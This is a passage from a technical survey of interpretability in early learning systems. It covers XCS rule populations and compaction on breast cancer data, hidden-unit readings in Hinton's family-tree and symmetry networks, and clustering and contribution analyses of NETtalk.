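Here f is how often the genetic algorithm runs, N is the size of the population, s_A is the fraction for the action set, and Δ is the average change from mutation, which is 0.5μ(2 − 3s_A) for a mutation rate of μ. With a mutation rate of 4%, the pressures balance when about 8% of positions are fixed, or roughly half a position in a six-bit rule. Rules for the multiplexer need three fixed positions, so without selection for accuracy XCS would generalize until its rules were useless. The equation predicted the outcome well in simple tests, such as a random Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 at random to each string of bits. Butz and colleagues called this the first theoretical confirmation of Wilson's hypothesis. The result confirms the drift towards generality, but the optimality hypothesis also requires selection for accuracy to stop that drift at the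 right point in every case. Butz and colleagues pointed out that this depends on the starting rules, which have to be general enough to cover the inputs and specific enough for some to be more accurate than others.

Generality alone can't distinguish the eight rules that solve the multiplexer. The rule "0#11##, answer 1" is also always right, because the first two data bits are both 1 and the address selects one of them. It matches eight inputs too, and there are seven more rules like it. Step 4 puts these rules at a disadvantage. Suppose the population holds one copy of each of these eight rules and one of each of the eight in the third column. The rule for 001### is the only one that matches two of its inputs, and it averages 58% of the total accuracy in its action sets. The rule for 0#11## shares every input with at least one other rule and averages 42%.

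The same mechanism causes trouble when the best rules have to overlap. If the answer is 1 whenever at least two of three bits are on, the shortest accurate rules for that answer are 11#, 1#1 and #11, and all three match 111. In *XCS Cannot Learn All Boolean Functions*, Ioannides, Barrett and Eder describe heavy overlap of this kind in their work using XCS to help check digital chip designs. They found XCS inadequate, especially when they judged its population of rules as well as its answers.

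Kovacs and Kerber, in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, used only the random rules that a system starts with and still got high accuracy on small Boolean functions. High accuracy on such a task therefore doesn't show that the system has found the short, general rules a person would want to read. Kovacs, in *What should a classifier system learn?*, suggests checking whether the rules themselves are complete, accurate, minimal and non-overlapping.

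### More rules than patients

On real data, XCS ends training with a population very different from the table above. The genetic algorithm produces new rules throughout training, so some of the final rules have had little or no testing. Others are narrow rules that more general ones have not yet displaced. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a public collection of about 700 cases, XCS predicted 96.4% correctly in one comparison, close to the other methods tested. But it typically uses more than 2,000 rules to do this, about three per case.

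Around 2001, Wilson wrote an algorithm to shrink such populations after training, a step called compaction. On the Wisconsin data, it produced much smaller rule sets that scored almost as well in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest. Wilson thought practitioners could readily interpret the remaining rules.

Others looked for faster methods and smaller sets. In *A New Compaction Algorithm for LCS Rules* (2012), Kharbat, Bull and Odeh objected that some compacted sets still needed XCS's weighted vote to produce an answer. A doctor couldn't use such a set without a computer, and a computer could just as well store all the original rules. Their algorithm scores each rule by the cases it gets right, with a penalty for those it gets wrong. For each case, it then takes the full system's vote and keeps the highest-scoring rule that supports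 the winning answer. This left 36.7 rules on average, with an accuracy of 98.1%, compared with 44 rules and 98.9% for an earlier algorithm by Dixon, Corne and Oates.

Both figures are higher than the 96.4% for XCS, but this doesn't show that compaction improved accuracy. The 96.4% comes from a different study, and Kharbat and colleagues give no accuracy for their own full population on the same test. They also don't say whether they tested the compacted sets on new cases or on the ones they had used to choose the rules.

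In 2007 the same three researchers, Kharbat, Bull and Odeh, had taken on a harder problem. *Mining Breast Cancer Data with XCS* used records of 1,150 cases from Frenchay Hospital in Bristol, each with 45 attributes, to predict which of three grades a tumour had. XCS got 80.1% right, compared with 77.4% for C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. But XCS had nearly 8,000 rules, while C4.5's trees amounted to about 70.

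In that study they rejected algorithms that choose rules by how well they cover the data, the approach they would later adopt themselves, because these throw away much of what XCS has learned. Instead they grouped similar rules into clusters and extracted the patterns the rules shared. The results were much worse than on the Wisconsin data:

| | Full population | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7,974 | 341 |
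| Accuracy | 93.75% | 65.13% |

The full population's accuracy in this comparison is higher than the 80.1% they report elsewhere, and they don't explain why. With either figure, compaction lowered accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, and the compacted rule set was both longer and less accurate than C4.5's.

In an unusual step, they then had a consultant pathologist rate 300 rules compacted from another XCS population and 85 rules from C4.5. None of the rules contradicted what he knew. He marked nine XCS rules and five C4.5 rules as interesting or new, and gave ten XCS rules and six C4.5 rules a usefulness of 4 out of 5. C4.5 therefore had the higher proportion on both measures, from a much shorter list. He still judged the XCS rules richer and more informative overall, and found that C4.5 had missed some well-known patterns, such as the link between the number of affected lymph nodes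 and how aggressive the cancer is. But he complained that the XCS list took longer to search and that some of its rules had too many conditions to use.

His comments on the C4.5 rules raise a problem for the whole approach. The rules he found most useful matched only three to ten patients, while those that matched many tended to be of little value. One rule, which correctly covered about 95 cases, assigned grade 3 if "sum" was greater than 5. He learned almost nothing from it, because pathologists usually work out the grade by adding three scores. XCS favours general rules because they are efficient, but on these data the most general rules described what a specialist already knew.

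### A summary or a replacement

A compacted rule set may not describe the system that XCS trained, because the redundant and half-trained rules take part in the system's decisions and removing them can change its answers. Suppose that three rules match a patient. One proposes "benign" and predicts 800. The other two propose "malignant". One of these is an established rule that predicts 950 and has a fitness of 0.2, and the other is a recent rule that predicts 400 and has a fitness of 0.1. The fitness-weighted average for "malignant" is (0.2 × 950 + 0.1 × 400)/0.3, or 767, so the system's answer is "benign". If someone deletes the recent rule, the average for "malignant" rises to 950 and the answer changes to "malignant".

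A similar score before and after compaction doesn't rule this out. Two rule sets that are each right on 96% of patients could disagree about 8% of them if they make their mistakes on different patients. A researcher who wants to describe the original system needs to measure fidelity, but Kharbat and colleagues report only accuracy. If the two accuracies in their table refer to the same patients, the compacted set must disagree with the full population on at least 28% of them.

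Some of their compacted rules also had the conclusion "G1 or G2 or G3", which covers every possible grade. No XCS rule proposes three answers at once. The clustering created these rules by merging others that disagreed, so it would be a mistake to read them as part of what XCS had learned.

Compaction can also remove accurate knowledge. On the multiplexer, XCS would still get every answer right without the eight rules that predict a payoff of 0, but it could no longer predict what a wrong answer earns. Bull notes that keeping this information gives XCS an advantage on some tasks that change over time.

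This matters little to a pathologist looking for new ideas, because a compacted rule is a hypothesis about tumours that has to be tested on more patients wherever it came from. It does matter if a hospital uses the full population to make decisions but shows its doctors the compacted set as the explanation. The hospital could avoid the problem by using the compacted set for the decisions too, but that set was much less accurate on the Frenchay data.

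### The claim of inherent interpretability today

Researchers now usually call this field evolutionary rule-based machine learning. In *Recent advances in evolutionary rule-based machine learning (2024 to 2026)*, Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) review 63 papers and present readability as one of the field's main attractions. They argue that people can understand how the rules divide up a problem, which helps earn trust in safety-critical systems and makes those systems easier to verify.

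Some newer systems avoid the problem with compaction by making the rule set small during training. SupRB, which learns to predict numbers, alternates between discovering rules and choosing a short, accurate combination of them. This short set is the model itself, so there is no separate model that it could misdescribe. HEROS also has separate phases for finding rules and assembling them. On some noisy data, HEROS beat an established system while using a tenth as many rules, but the older system did better on three of five multiplexer tasks.

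Other systems keep the rules but move much of the learning into neural networks. X-KAN attaches a small neural network to each rule, so the condition specifies where the rule applies and the network computes the answer. Another system first uses a neural network to compress images into a few numbers, then learns rules about those numbers. These rules are easy to print, but their conditions refer to quantities that no person defined, much like the tags in Holland's internal messages.

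One experiment suggests that the rules may contribute little in such hybrids. Schönberner and Tomforde switched off the genetic algorithm in a version of XCS whose rules used neural networks to make their predictions. With fewer than 60 randomly created rules on average, the system did as well as before or better. When the rules used simple linear formulas instead, the system needed the genetic algorithm to perform adequately. Most of what the neural version had learned was therefore probably in the networks, and a person who read only the rules' conditions would miss it.

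Applications raise a similar difficulty. One system classifies stages of sleep with 89.2% accuracy by combining XCS and UCS with several other kinds of classifier. Its designers present its readable rules as a reason for sleep specialists to trust it. But the final answer also depends on the other classifiers and on how the system combines them, so the rules explain only part of it.

Researchers commonly compare rule-based models by their number of rules and average error. Two models can match on both and still have quite different rules, so Pätzel and colleagues have proposed a metric that compares the rules' conditions. Performance tests have also become tougher. Steinberger and colleagues ran XCS on 51 problems from five established benchmarks for learning by trial and error. It was competitive on the simpler problems and coped well with noise, but failed completely on two of the benchmarks.

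None of these numbers measures whether a person can follow the rules. Michael Heider, one of the survey's authors, argues from an application in manufacturing that people need different things from an explanation, so developers have to establish those needs for each project. Even when a system works perfectly, its output can take considerable effort to read. *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* describes a descendant of XCS that solved the multiplexer for inputs of any length, but interpreting its output took two days' work.

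## The symmetry and family-tree networks of 1986: reading single units

Neural networks learn weights rather than readable rules, but Rumelhart and colleagues printed weights from two small networks in their 1986 *Nature* paper and explained what some of the hidden units did. One network detects symmetry in a row of bits, and the other answers questions about two families.

### A network that detects symmetry

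The symmetry network has six input units, each on or off. Its output unit should come on when the pattern reads the same in both directions, as 101101 does. A single input is no evidence of symmetry either way, so a network can't solve the problem just by adding up its inputs. It needs hidden units. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, backpropagation had found a solution with only two, here called A and B:

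| Weight from input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hidden unit A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| To hidden unit B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

In each row, the right half mirrors the left with the signs reversed. For the input 101101, unit A receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and so does unit B. Both have a negative bias, so both stay off. The output unit then receives only its bias of 6.4, for which the logistic function gives about 0.998.

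The input 110100 is not symmetric. Unit A receives 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4 and comes on, while unit B receives −3.5 and stays off. The connection from A to the output unit has a weight of −8.8, so if A is fully on, the output unit's total input is 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4 and its activation drops to about 0.08. The network needs both hidden units because an imbalance can be positive or negative, and each unit responds to only one sign.

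The asymmetric patterns 110100 and its opposite, 001011, come closest to cancelling, but even they don't cancel completely, because the sizes of the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4. If inputs 1 and 6 differ, they contribute 14.2 in one direction, and the other two pairs can offset at most 7.2 + 3.6 = 10.8 of it. If 1 and 6 match but 3 and 4 differ, those contribute 7.2, and the remaining pair can offset only 3.6. If only 2 and 5 differ, nothing offsets their 3.6. With a ratio of 1:2:3, the largest weight would be 10.8 instead of 14.2, so the total for 110100 would be exactly zero and the network would classify it as symmetric.

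This reading accounts for every weight and all 64 inputs, and it predicts what would happen if someone changed the weights. It also fits the results in *Learning by back-propagating*, where a programmer who publishes as jerryy33 retrained the network and found mirrored weights of about 3, 6 and 12. Such networks can easily get stuck during training, because only eight of the 64 patterns are symmetric and a network that always outputs "not symmetric" is right 87.5% of the time.

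### Two families with the same shape

Hinton (1986) describes the second network more fully in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. The network's data are two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people in three generations. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife and nephew, connect the people. The network receives a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and must turn on the output units for the right answers, here Colin's two aunts. The two trees contain 104 such facts.

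The input has one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships. The person units feed a layer of six hidden units, and the relationship units feed another six. Both groups of six connect to a central layer of 12 units, which connects through another layer of six to the 24 output units. Hinton gave each person a separate input unit so that the input would contain no clue to the right features. For example, nothing in the input indicates that Colin is English, young or anybody's son.

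In two runs from different random starting weights, Hinton trained the network on 100 facts and tested it on the other four. An answer counted as correct if the right output unit was above 0.5 and all the others were below it. The network got all four facts right in one run and three in the other. (The *Nature* paper mentions only the perfect score.) Eight answers are a small sample, but the test was hard in one respect. The person in each test question had appeared in training only with answers other than the correct one, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have done badly.

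### What the person units encoded

To see what the network had learned about people, Hinton drew a diagram of the weights from the 24 person inputs to the six hidden units above them. Each hidden unit has its own panel, with the weights from the English people in the top row and those from their Italian counterparts directly below. White rectangles are positive weights, black ones are negative, and larger rectangles show weights of greater magnitude.

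Such a diagram shows more than weights usually do, because only one person input is on at a time and the inputs can't interact as they do in Craven's five-input unit. The weight from the active input and the bias completely determine the hidden unit's activation, so the 24 weights in a panel amount to a full list of the unit's responses.

Unit 1 mainly distinguishes English people from Italians, so its two rows differ. Most of the other units ignore nationality, and their two rows look much alike. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one. Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. An English person and their Italian counterpart therefore have very similar patterns over the six units, and what the network learns about one family carries over to the other. The test results fit this reading, because in every case the network also slightly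 activated the corresponding person in the wrong family.

None of the six person units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He thought the choice of relationships probably explained it, since words like "aunt" and "father" already fix the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question adds nothing. One of the six relationship units served only to predict the sex of the answer. Hinton expected that a neutral term such as "spouse" would have made the network more likely to encode the first person's sex.

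Hinton points out that, instead of saying that activity in a unit means "old", one can list the people for whom the unit is active, which avoids "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what old means. Such a list shows what the unit responds to, but not how the rest of the network uses it. One way to test this would be to hold unit 1 at its Italian value while asking for Colin's aunts. If the unit carries nationality, the answer should shift towards the Italian side, but Hinton reports no experiment of this kind. He does describe a hypothetical unit in the central layer that comes on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and then favours old people as answers. In all, he labels four of the network's 30 hidden units.

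### Why these readings worked

Hinton had drawn the family trees himself, so he knew they had generations and branches and could recognise these in a pattern of black and white rectangles. He gives no labels for units 3, 4 and 5, which may encode distinctions that were just as useful to the network but have no everyday name.

The narrow layer made the units easier to read too. It had only six units for 24 people, so each unit had to respond to a group of people, and the groups that reduced the error were the ones that mattered for family relationships. The network was also tiny, with fewer than 600 weights, and the diagram of person units shows 144 of them.

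Hinton also changed the training to make the weights easier to interpret. After each update, he shrank every weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay. Over 1,500 sweeps, decay alone would reduce a weight to 5% of its original size, so any large weight in the final diagram was there because it reduced the error. Without decay, the network reached negligible error after only 573 sweeps, so most of the training time went into making the weights readable.

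As a side effect, weight decay can make single units harder to read. It favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights, and replacing one unit of weight w with two units of weight w/2 halves that sum, since (w/2)² + (w/2)² = w²/2. Hinton notes that two units sometimes end up sharing a function for this reason.

Later versions of the task suggest that some of Hinton's labels are more robust than others. In 2026 the Sutro Group, which has re-implemented 53 test problems from Hinton's work, described a new version in *Family trees / kinship task*. Six of ten runs learned all the training facts, and the average score on the held-out facts was 1.9 out of 4. The group considers this a faithful match, but only because it gives Hinton's score as 2 out of 4. In the run it illustrates, three units separate English from Italian people, two encode generation and three encode branch, with two units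 encoding both nationality and branch.

Hinton's units were tidier, but it is hard to say why, because the Sutro Group left out weight decay, used a different activation function and error measure, and built a slightly different family tree. In jerryy33's version, some units encode nationality and others encode generation, though noisily, and some of the weights make no sense.

Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, replaced the layered network with a simpler design. Each person becomes a short list of numbers, and each relationship becomes a matrix that turns one person's list into something close to another's. They count 112 facts instead of 104 by treating Colin's two aunts, and similar pairs, as separate facts. They say the 1986 network generalized poorly when many facts were missing from its training. The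 new method could usually complete all 112 after training on 84. When they used three numbers per person, the third was almost a feature for nationality. Different runs produced different solutions that generalized about equally well, but nationality has appeared in every version of the task.

### Why a unit may have no name

Under the theory of the time, one would expect features to be spread over several units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart contrast distributed representations, where each item is a pattern over many units, with local ones, where each item has its own unit.

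Their main argument for distributed representations is efficiency. Suppose a network has to record the position of a dot on a plane. With a local code, each unit covers its own small zone, so the dot turns on one unit. The alternative, coarse coding, gives each unit a large circle that overlaps with many others, and the dot turns on every unit whose circle contains it. One active unit then narrows the position down only to a large circle, but the area where all the active circles overlap is very small. For n units with zones of radius r in a space of k dimensions:

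accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1)

In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less precise. This works only if the items are well spread out, because several items close together would turn on overlapping sets of units that couldn't be distinguished.

The same argument applies to items such as words. Suppose a network translates words into features of their meaning, and each hidden unit responds to 40 different words. Each word turns on ten hidden units, and a feature comes on only if all ten support it. If 1% of words have a given feature, the chance that one active unit wrongly supports it is 1 − 0.99^39, or about 32%. The chance that all ten do so is about one in 78,000. The network would rarely make a mistake, even though none of its hidden units would stand for a particular word.

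Hinton and colleagues trained a small network of this kind to link 20 strings of letters to randomly chosen meanings. It had 20 hidden units, enough to give each string its own, but training didn't assign them that way. The network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one hidden unit typically caused a few more errors on several words rather than the loss of a single word, so someone who tried to name a unit by looking for the missing word would not have found one. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of a different word.

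Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that local codes have advantages. A local network is easier to build and understand because its structure matches the structure of the knowledge. Having a single unit for a concept makes it possible to attach a name or any other arbitrary fact to it. A local code is also reasonable when many items have to be active at once, where coarse coding fails. But Hinton and colleagues warn that even someone who has set every connection by hand can have an "illusory" understanding of a network if its behaviour depends on how all the units influence one another.

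The family-tree network's code for people is distributed, since Colin is a pattern over six units, but its code for nationality is nearly local. A researcher can therefore say what some units represent even though no single unit stands for a person.

### Bands in a unit's activation

In the 1990s a group of psychologists and philosophers argued that single units were easier to read than this theory implied if the reader looked at how active a unit was, not just whether it was on. Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995), in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, trained a network to classify 576 short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", by type and validity. Its ten hidden units were value units, whose response follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at one particular total input and falls off on either side.

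Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, explains the method. After training, the researchers ran all 576 arguments through the network again and recorded every hidden unit's activation. For each unit, they plotted the activations as dots along a line, with a little random vertical scatter to keep the dots apart. The dots often fell into separate bands. The researchers then looked for what the arguments in a band had in common, meaning an input bit that never changed, or two bits that were always equal or always opposite. The clearest case was unit 8:

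| Band | Arguments | Average activation | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | The first premise uses "or" |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | The first premise uses "if … then" |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | The first premise uses "not both … and" |

Treating both 0.03 and 0.11 as "off" would have hidden the distinction between "or" and "if … then". But Berkeley admits that unit 8 was not typical. In unit 3, one band near zero contained 456 arguments with nothing identifiable in common, and another band took five conditions to describe.

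Every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" produced the same combination of bands across the ten units. When the researchers combined the properties of those bands, they got the textbook rule for this kind of argument with one condition missing. The network didn't check that B was negated in both places or in neither, because the limited set of training arguments never required it to. It might therefore accept an invalid argument that broke only that condition, and its score on the training set could not have revealed this.

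Berkeley then suggested that such networks might count as symbolic systems after all. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, replied with a larger version of Hinton's task that had six families and 312 questions. They found bands in all six hidden units, but most didn't correspond to any one concept. One band contained questions about the spouses of certain grandparents and about the parents of certain people in the next generation.

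The network identifies people by combining such bands, which is coarse coding again. When asked for Victoria's father, four hidden units each fall into a band that fits several people, but only one place in the family tree fits all four. When asked for her mother, three of the units stay in the same band and one moves. This is more surprising here than in Hinton's network, which had to learn generation for itself, because Piercey and Dawson had built sex and generation into the input, and even a task made of nameable features doesn't guarantee hidden units that match them.

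Piercey and Dawson also objected that Berkeley had considered only what the bands stand for, not how the network combines them. Two of their hidden units have bands with clear labels, such as "family 5", but the network needs both units to output the right family. The argument later moved to experiments in which Dawson and Piercey removed units from the logic network. These were inconclusive, because the effects they relied on disappeared with a threshold closer to the one in the original study.

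The band method was designed for units with a bell-shaped response, and the activation function still affects what a reader can find. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) compares networks trained on several small cognitive tasks. In networks with softplus units, whose output is never negative, 74% of the units specialized in one of two tasks. In networks with tanh units, whose output runs from −1 to 1, the researchers found no such division when they examined units one at a time, but they did find it in weighted combinations of units. Later tools such as sparse autoencoders also analyze such combinations.

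The Sutro Group's version of the family-tree network, which also uses tanh units, shows the same thing on a small scale. Its nationality feature is spread over three units, two of which also encode branch. But when the group calculated the weighted combination of the six units that varies most across the 24 people, that combination separated the English from the Italians, and the combination with the next most variation separated the generations.

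## NETtalk: reading groups of units by clustering and removal

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network trained to turn written English into speech sounds. Its standard version had 18,629 weights, more than 30 times as many as Hinton's family-tree network. Hinton could print every weight leading into his person units and name some of the units, but NETtalk was too big for that.

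The network takes a window of seven letters as input and should output the sound of the middle one. The three letters on each side supply the context needed to distinguish the c in "cat" from the c in "city". Each position in the window has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 is on. These 203 inputs feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one outputs stand for features of speech, such as "nasal" or the height of the tongue, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. The program then picks the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, whose code is closest to the output.

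Sejnowski and Rosenberg first trained NETtalk on 1,024 words of a first-grade child's conversation. After 50 passes, it chose the right phoneme 95% of the time, and it scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child without further training. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary, then scored 77% on the whole dictionary of about 20,000 words. *NetTalk Corpus*, the notes issued with the data, mentions a later, unpublished experiment with an 11-letter window, in which a network trained on 18,000 words got 92% of the phonemes right in 2,000 new words.

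These scores count individual sounds. A version that got 90% of the sounds right in new words got only 49% of the whole words right. Much of the task was also easy. A network with no hidden units reached 82% on the common words, so the hidden layer accounts for only the last 16 points.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that NETtalk was too small to have memorised the dictionary. Its weights needed only about four bits each, or about 80,000 bits in total, while the dictionary contained nearly 2,000,000. But the network whose hidden units they analysed had learned only the 1,000 common words. That is a twentieth of the dictionary, or about 100,000 bits, and less if common words are short, so size alone doesn't rule out rote learning by that network. The scores on new words are better evidence that such networks had learned regularities.

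### Why single units gave little

Hinton's diagram of weights was easy to read because only one person input was on at a time. In NETtalk, seven inputs are on at once, and the window can hold about 17 billion different strings. A diagram of a unit's 203 incoming weights would show what each letter in each position adds to the unit's total input, but not which combinations turn the unit on in real words.

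Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore recorded activations instead. For a typical input, about 16 of the 80 hidden units were highly active and most of the others had little or no activation. One unit responded only to vowels, and a few others had equally clear roles, but most were involved in several regularities. When they trained NETtalk again from different random weights, they couldn't match even the units with clear roles in one network to units that had the same role in another.

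### From activations to a tree

They instead looked at all 80 hidden units together. For each pair of a letter and a sound, such as the c in "cat", they averaged each unit's activation over all occurrences of that pair. The training words contained 79 pairs, so this gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest vectors or groups until one group remains.

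A network with two hidden units is enough to show the procedure. Suppose c has the activations (0.1, 0.9) in "cat" and (0.3, 0.5) in "act". Its average is (0.2, 0.7). Suppose the other averages are (0.9, 0.2) for a as in "bat", (0.8, 0.4) for e as in "bet" and (0.1, 0.8) for k as in "keep". The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of their squared differences:

| Distance | e | c | k |
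|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| e | | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| c | | | 0.14 |

The closest two are c and k, so they merge first, at 0.14. Sejnowski and Rosenberg defined the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members, so the new group is 1.00 from a and 0.81 from e. The smallest remaining distance is 0.22, between a and e, so they merge next. The two groups then join at 1.00, the distance from a to k. The resulting tree has a vowel branch and a consonant branch, each of which splits into two short branches.

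The clustering procedure had no information about which letters were vowels. But it would produce a tree with two main branches from any four vectors, including random ones. The lengths of the branches matter as much as their order, because a split means little if the members of a group are nearly as far from one another as from members of the other group.

### Vowels, consonants and spelling

The real tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowels grouped mainly by letter, so different sounds of the same letter tended to fall together, while consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the same hierarchy appeared each time, with some differences in detail. They concluded that researchers should look for a network's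 stable properties in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

The main split, between vowels and consonants, might have come partly from the output code Sejnowski and Rosenberg had chosen. Features such as "stop" and "nasal" apply only to consonants, while tongue height applies almost only to vowels, so the hidden layer had to support different kinds of output for the two groups. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, removed this influence by training a version with a separate output unit for each phoneme. He averaged its hidden activations over 1,000 new words, this time by phoneme alone, and the split remained with only two exceptions.

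The finer groups were the other way round. Rosenberg's vowels grouped by how a speaker makes them, first by whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth and then by its height. His consonants grouped by letter. One group contained the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which can be spelled using the letter t. The change of output code probably explains the consonants, since similar sounds no longer had similar codes. Rosenberg found a different explanation for the vowels by going back to the dictionary.

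He had first confirmed the pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain the correlations among many measurements. For ten simple vowels, three factors accounted for 68% of the variation. Low vowels scored highly on one, back vowels on another and front vowels on the third. He could reconstruct the textbook values for tongue position and height from these scores, with a correlation of 0.96 for each. That is far above the correlation of nearly 0.6 that fitting three factors to ten vowels would give even with random numbers. The network's mistakes showed a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, though these narrowly missed statistical significance.

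Rosenberg then counted how often each vowel sound goes with each letter in the dictionary, and found that vowels made in similar ways have similar spellings. The vowels of "boot" and "book", for instance, both go with o or u about equally often. These counts alone were enough to reconstruct tongue position with a correlation of 0.95, so NETtalk need not have learned a model of the human mouth. The correlation for height was lower, at 0.79, which suggests that the network used neighbouring letters to get the rest of the information about height.

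Most of what the network had learned is therefore more safely described as "vowels with similar spellings" than as "front vowels and back vowels". The spelling description also helps reconcile the two vowel results, because a network that groups vowels by letter will put many front vowels together. Neither paper reports a tree for an untrained network. Such a tree would probably show some grouping by letter too, since two examples with the same middle letter share an input.

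### What distance leaves out

Clustering soon became a common way to read networks, and Jeffrey Elman used it on the words in a network that predicts sentences. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* tested it on a later relative of NETtalk, which had 300 hidden units and pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly, including the irregular ones. The clustering tree, built from 65 averages, looked sensible apart from a few oddities, such as k being grouped with the silent letters.

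Bullinaria then clustered individual words containing the letter i, and the resulting tree put many exceptions in the wrong place. "Give" was among the words with a long i, near "gibe", and "pint" was among those with a short i, near "tint". Anyone relying on the tree would have predicted that the network mispronounced both.

This can happen because the output layer multiplies each hidden activation by a weight instead of using the distance between vectors, so a small difference in one unit can matter more than a large difference in another. Suppose two hidden units have activations of (0.9, 0.3) for "gibe", (0.8, 0.5) for "give" and (0.2, 0.6) for "tint". "Give" is much closer to "gibe" (a distance of 0.22) than to "tint" (0.61). But if the output unit for short i has weights of 0 from the first hidden unit and 20 from the second, and a bias of −8, its total is −2 for "gibe", 2 for "give"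 and 4 for "tint", so it stays off for "gibe" and comes on for the other two.

The distances in Bullinaria's trees were also very similar. The 65 averages had a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.6, so he doubted that clustering made much sense there.

A tree of activations can show that information is present in a layer and which examples have similar patterns there, but not whether the next layer uses those similarities. NETtalk rarely confuses vowels with consonants, so its output layer must use some difference between their activation patterns, but the tree doesn't show which part of that difference it uses.

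Searching the activations for a particular distinction can find a separation by chance. Bullinaria used discriminant analysis to find the weighted combination of hidden units that best separated long i from short i. The analysis separated the 160 examples perfectly, but it did equally well after he assigned them to two groups at random, because 300 units offer so many combinations that one will nearly always separate the groups.

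He solved this by using the weights the network had learned. For each word, he calculated the total input to the output units for long i and short i, and plotted one against the other. "Give" and "pint" now fell on the correct sides, though exceptions like "pint" tended to lie close to the border. The method works well only when each output unit stands for one phoneme and there is a single hidden layer.

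### Adding up contributions

In 1989, Sanger had proposed contribution analysis, a method that includes the output weights. According to Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, he defined a hidden unit's contribution to an output unit as the hidden unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them and by the sign of the correct answer. A positive contribution pushes the output towards the correct answer, and a negative one pushes it away.

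Suppose an output unit should be on and has a bias of −2, and three hidden units feed it. Its total is 1.7, which gives an output of 0.85:

| Hidden unit | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Output without this unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.90 |

Unit A has the largest weight and unit C is the most active, but only removing unit B changes the answer. In a network with one hidden layer, researchers can use the contributions to find the effect of removing any one unit without rerunning the network.

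Sanger applied this to a small version of NETtalk. The result is a three-dimensional array with a number for every combination of input, hidden unit and output unit. A slice of the array for one output unit shows which hidden units jointly produce that output, and a slice for one hidden unit shows which outputs it contributes to. Sanger summarised each slice with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations that vary most.

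The method requires choices that can change the result. Shultz and Elman used it on networks that had learned to tell two interlocking spirals apart. Every point on one spiral has a mirror image on the other, so multiplying the contributions by the sign of the correct answer made the two spirals look alike and hid the distinction the networks had learned. The sign also depends on the researcher knowing the correct answer, which isn't available to the network when it runs. In *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane (1994) found that using correlations between contributions in the summary step puts them all on the same scale, which discards the differences in size that made them worth calculating. They got more valid results from covariances, which keep those differences.

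### Removing units and damaging weights

In *Skeletonization* (1989), Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through all the training examples for each unit. To save time, they imagined a dial on each unit, set to 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and used a form of backpropagation to calculate how fast the error changes as the dial moves from 1. This estimates the relevance of all the units at once, but it assumes that the error changes at the same rate until the dial reaches 0.

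In one test, four inputs had correlations of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 with the correct answer, and the first was sufficient on its own. Their average weights were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01, in the same order as the correlations. The first input's relevance was 5.36 and the second's was close to zero, although someone reading the weights would have thought the second fairly important.

Mozer and Smolensky then removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated these steps, hoping to get a network simple enough to describe with a few rules. They tested the method on the multiplexer task, which researchers also use for XCS. Networks trained with only four hidden units failed to learn the task in 17% of runs, while networks that started with eight and shrank to four always learned it.

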